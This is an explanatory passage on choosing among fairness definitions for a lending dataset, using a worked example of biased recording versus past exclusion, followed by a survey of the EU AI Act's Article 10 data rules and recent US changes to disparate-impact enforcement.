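Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from Binns in which a lender's records show that women repaid their loans less often than men. This may be because lenders gave men more time to pay, or because women were more often single parents, which made repayment harder. The choice of definition depends heavily on the history behind the difference.

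Suppose a file covers 100 people in each group. X records whether a person's credit history is clean, and Y whether they repaid their latest loan. For simplicity, everyone with a clean history has Y = 1 and everyone else has Y = 0. In group 1, 80 people have a clean history, compared with 60 in group 0. The parity gap is 20 percentage points, and the lowest BER is 0.40.

This file could result from biased recording. In each group, 60 people pay on time, 20 pay late and 20 never pay. The lender records late payers in group 1 as having repaid, but those in group 0 as having defaulted.

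The same file could result from past exclusion. In this case, the records are accurate. In each group, 60 people would repay in any circumstances, 20 would repay only if they had a secure job, and 20 would default regardless. Employers gave secure jobs to people in group 1 and refused them to people in group 0.

| Definition | If recording was biased | If employers excluded group 0 |
|---|---|---|
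| Statistical parity | Fails by 20 points; equal rates would match behaviour | Fails by 20 points; equal rates would misstate who repaid |
| Epsilon-fairness | BER of 0.40; a repair would hide a false difference | BER of 0.40; a repair would hide a real difference in repayment |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails; a change of group would change the records of 40 late payers | Fails; a change of group would change whether 40 people repaid |

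The file fails all three tests under both histories, but the histories support different remedies.

The case for statistical parity is stronger when the records are biased. Counting late payers the same way in both groups would make the default rates equal and the records consistent. Equal rates don't guarantee accurate records, however. If the lender changed 20 of group 0's 40 recorded defaults to repayments at random, about 10 of the changes would go to people who never paid. Under counterfactual fairness, the late payers' records are the ones that should change, but the file doesn't show who they are. The case for epsilon-fairness is also stronger here, because the difference it hides comes from the biased recording.

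If past exclusion caused the difference between the groups, that is a reason to choose counterfactual fairness, which can count the difference as unfair while accepting that it exists. The 20 people in group 0 who needed secure jobs did default, but they would have repaid had they belonged to group 1. Someone who considers the exclusion unjust could still choose parity, as Binns suggests. Equal rates would then compensate group 0, at some cost to the lender, rather than correct the records.

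Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe another possibility, in which the lender itself causes the defaults. A bank might charge one group higher interest, which makes that group's loans harder to repay. The records would be accurate, but the bank would be justifying its refusal of later applicants by a difference it had created.

They looked for three problems in 14 standard fairness datasets: outcomes that are poor substitutes for what matters, selective samples, and policies, such as interest rates, that affect outcomes. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. Of the common fairness measures they tested on predictors, parity was the least sensitive to these problems. That advantage doesn't carry over to parity in a dataset, because a dataset's parity gap depends on the recorded outcomes, unlike a predictor's.

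All these histories can produce the same 200 rows, so any statistic calculated from the file would be the same for each of them. More rows of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes the same point about arrest records: actual reoffending is usually impossible to measure, so people have to make an assumption about it.

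Evidence from outside the file can help detect biased recording. The dates on which money reached the lender would reveal it directly. Boeschoten and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect measures of the true outcome, which here might include records of rent and phone payments. If the groups made those payments equally reliably, biased recording by the lender would be more likely. But Boeschoten and colleagues' basic model assumes that the measures are unrelated once the true outcome is known. If landlords and phone companies were also more lenient towards group 1, their records would repeat the bias.

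### What the law requires of data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers data used to train and test high-risk AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires developers to look for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", where applicable for the groups the system will be used on.

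The article doesn't specify which properties are appropriate, and it doesn't test parity, epsilon-fairness or counterfactual fairness. It does require data practices to cover the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A lender would therefore have to address whether its file measures repayment or the lender's own leniency. Removing errors would help if the recording was biased, but if past exclusion led to real defaults, relabelling them as repayments would add errors.

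These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. It also moved the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias into a new Article 4a and extended them to more organisations. These organisations may use special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, only if other data isn't sufficient, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Allowing this use partly addresses the worry that protecting S prevents audits.

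US law has long used disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in Griggs. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to end liability for it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). Under the order, agencies must give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and review pending cases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025).

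Several agencies have since gone further. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed or narrowed three protections in its equal-credit rules. Two organisations sued over this on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents them.

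An executive order can't repeal a statute, and SHRM's *New Executive Order Seeks to Limit Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that employers may still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. But US law doesn't prescribe any of the three definitions. The 80 percent rule comes closest because it compares groups' selection rates, but it is a guideline about evidence and allows unequal rates. Hertweck and colleagues cite research showing that companies selling algorithmic hiring tools nevertheless treat it as a strict requirement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
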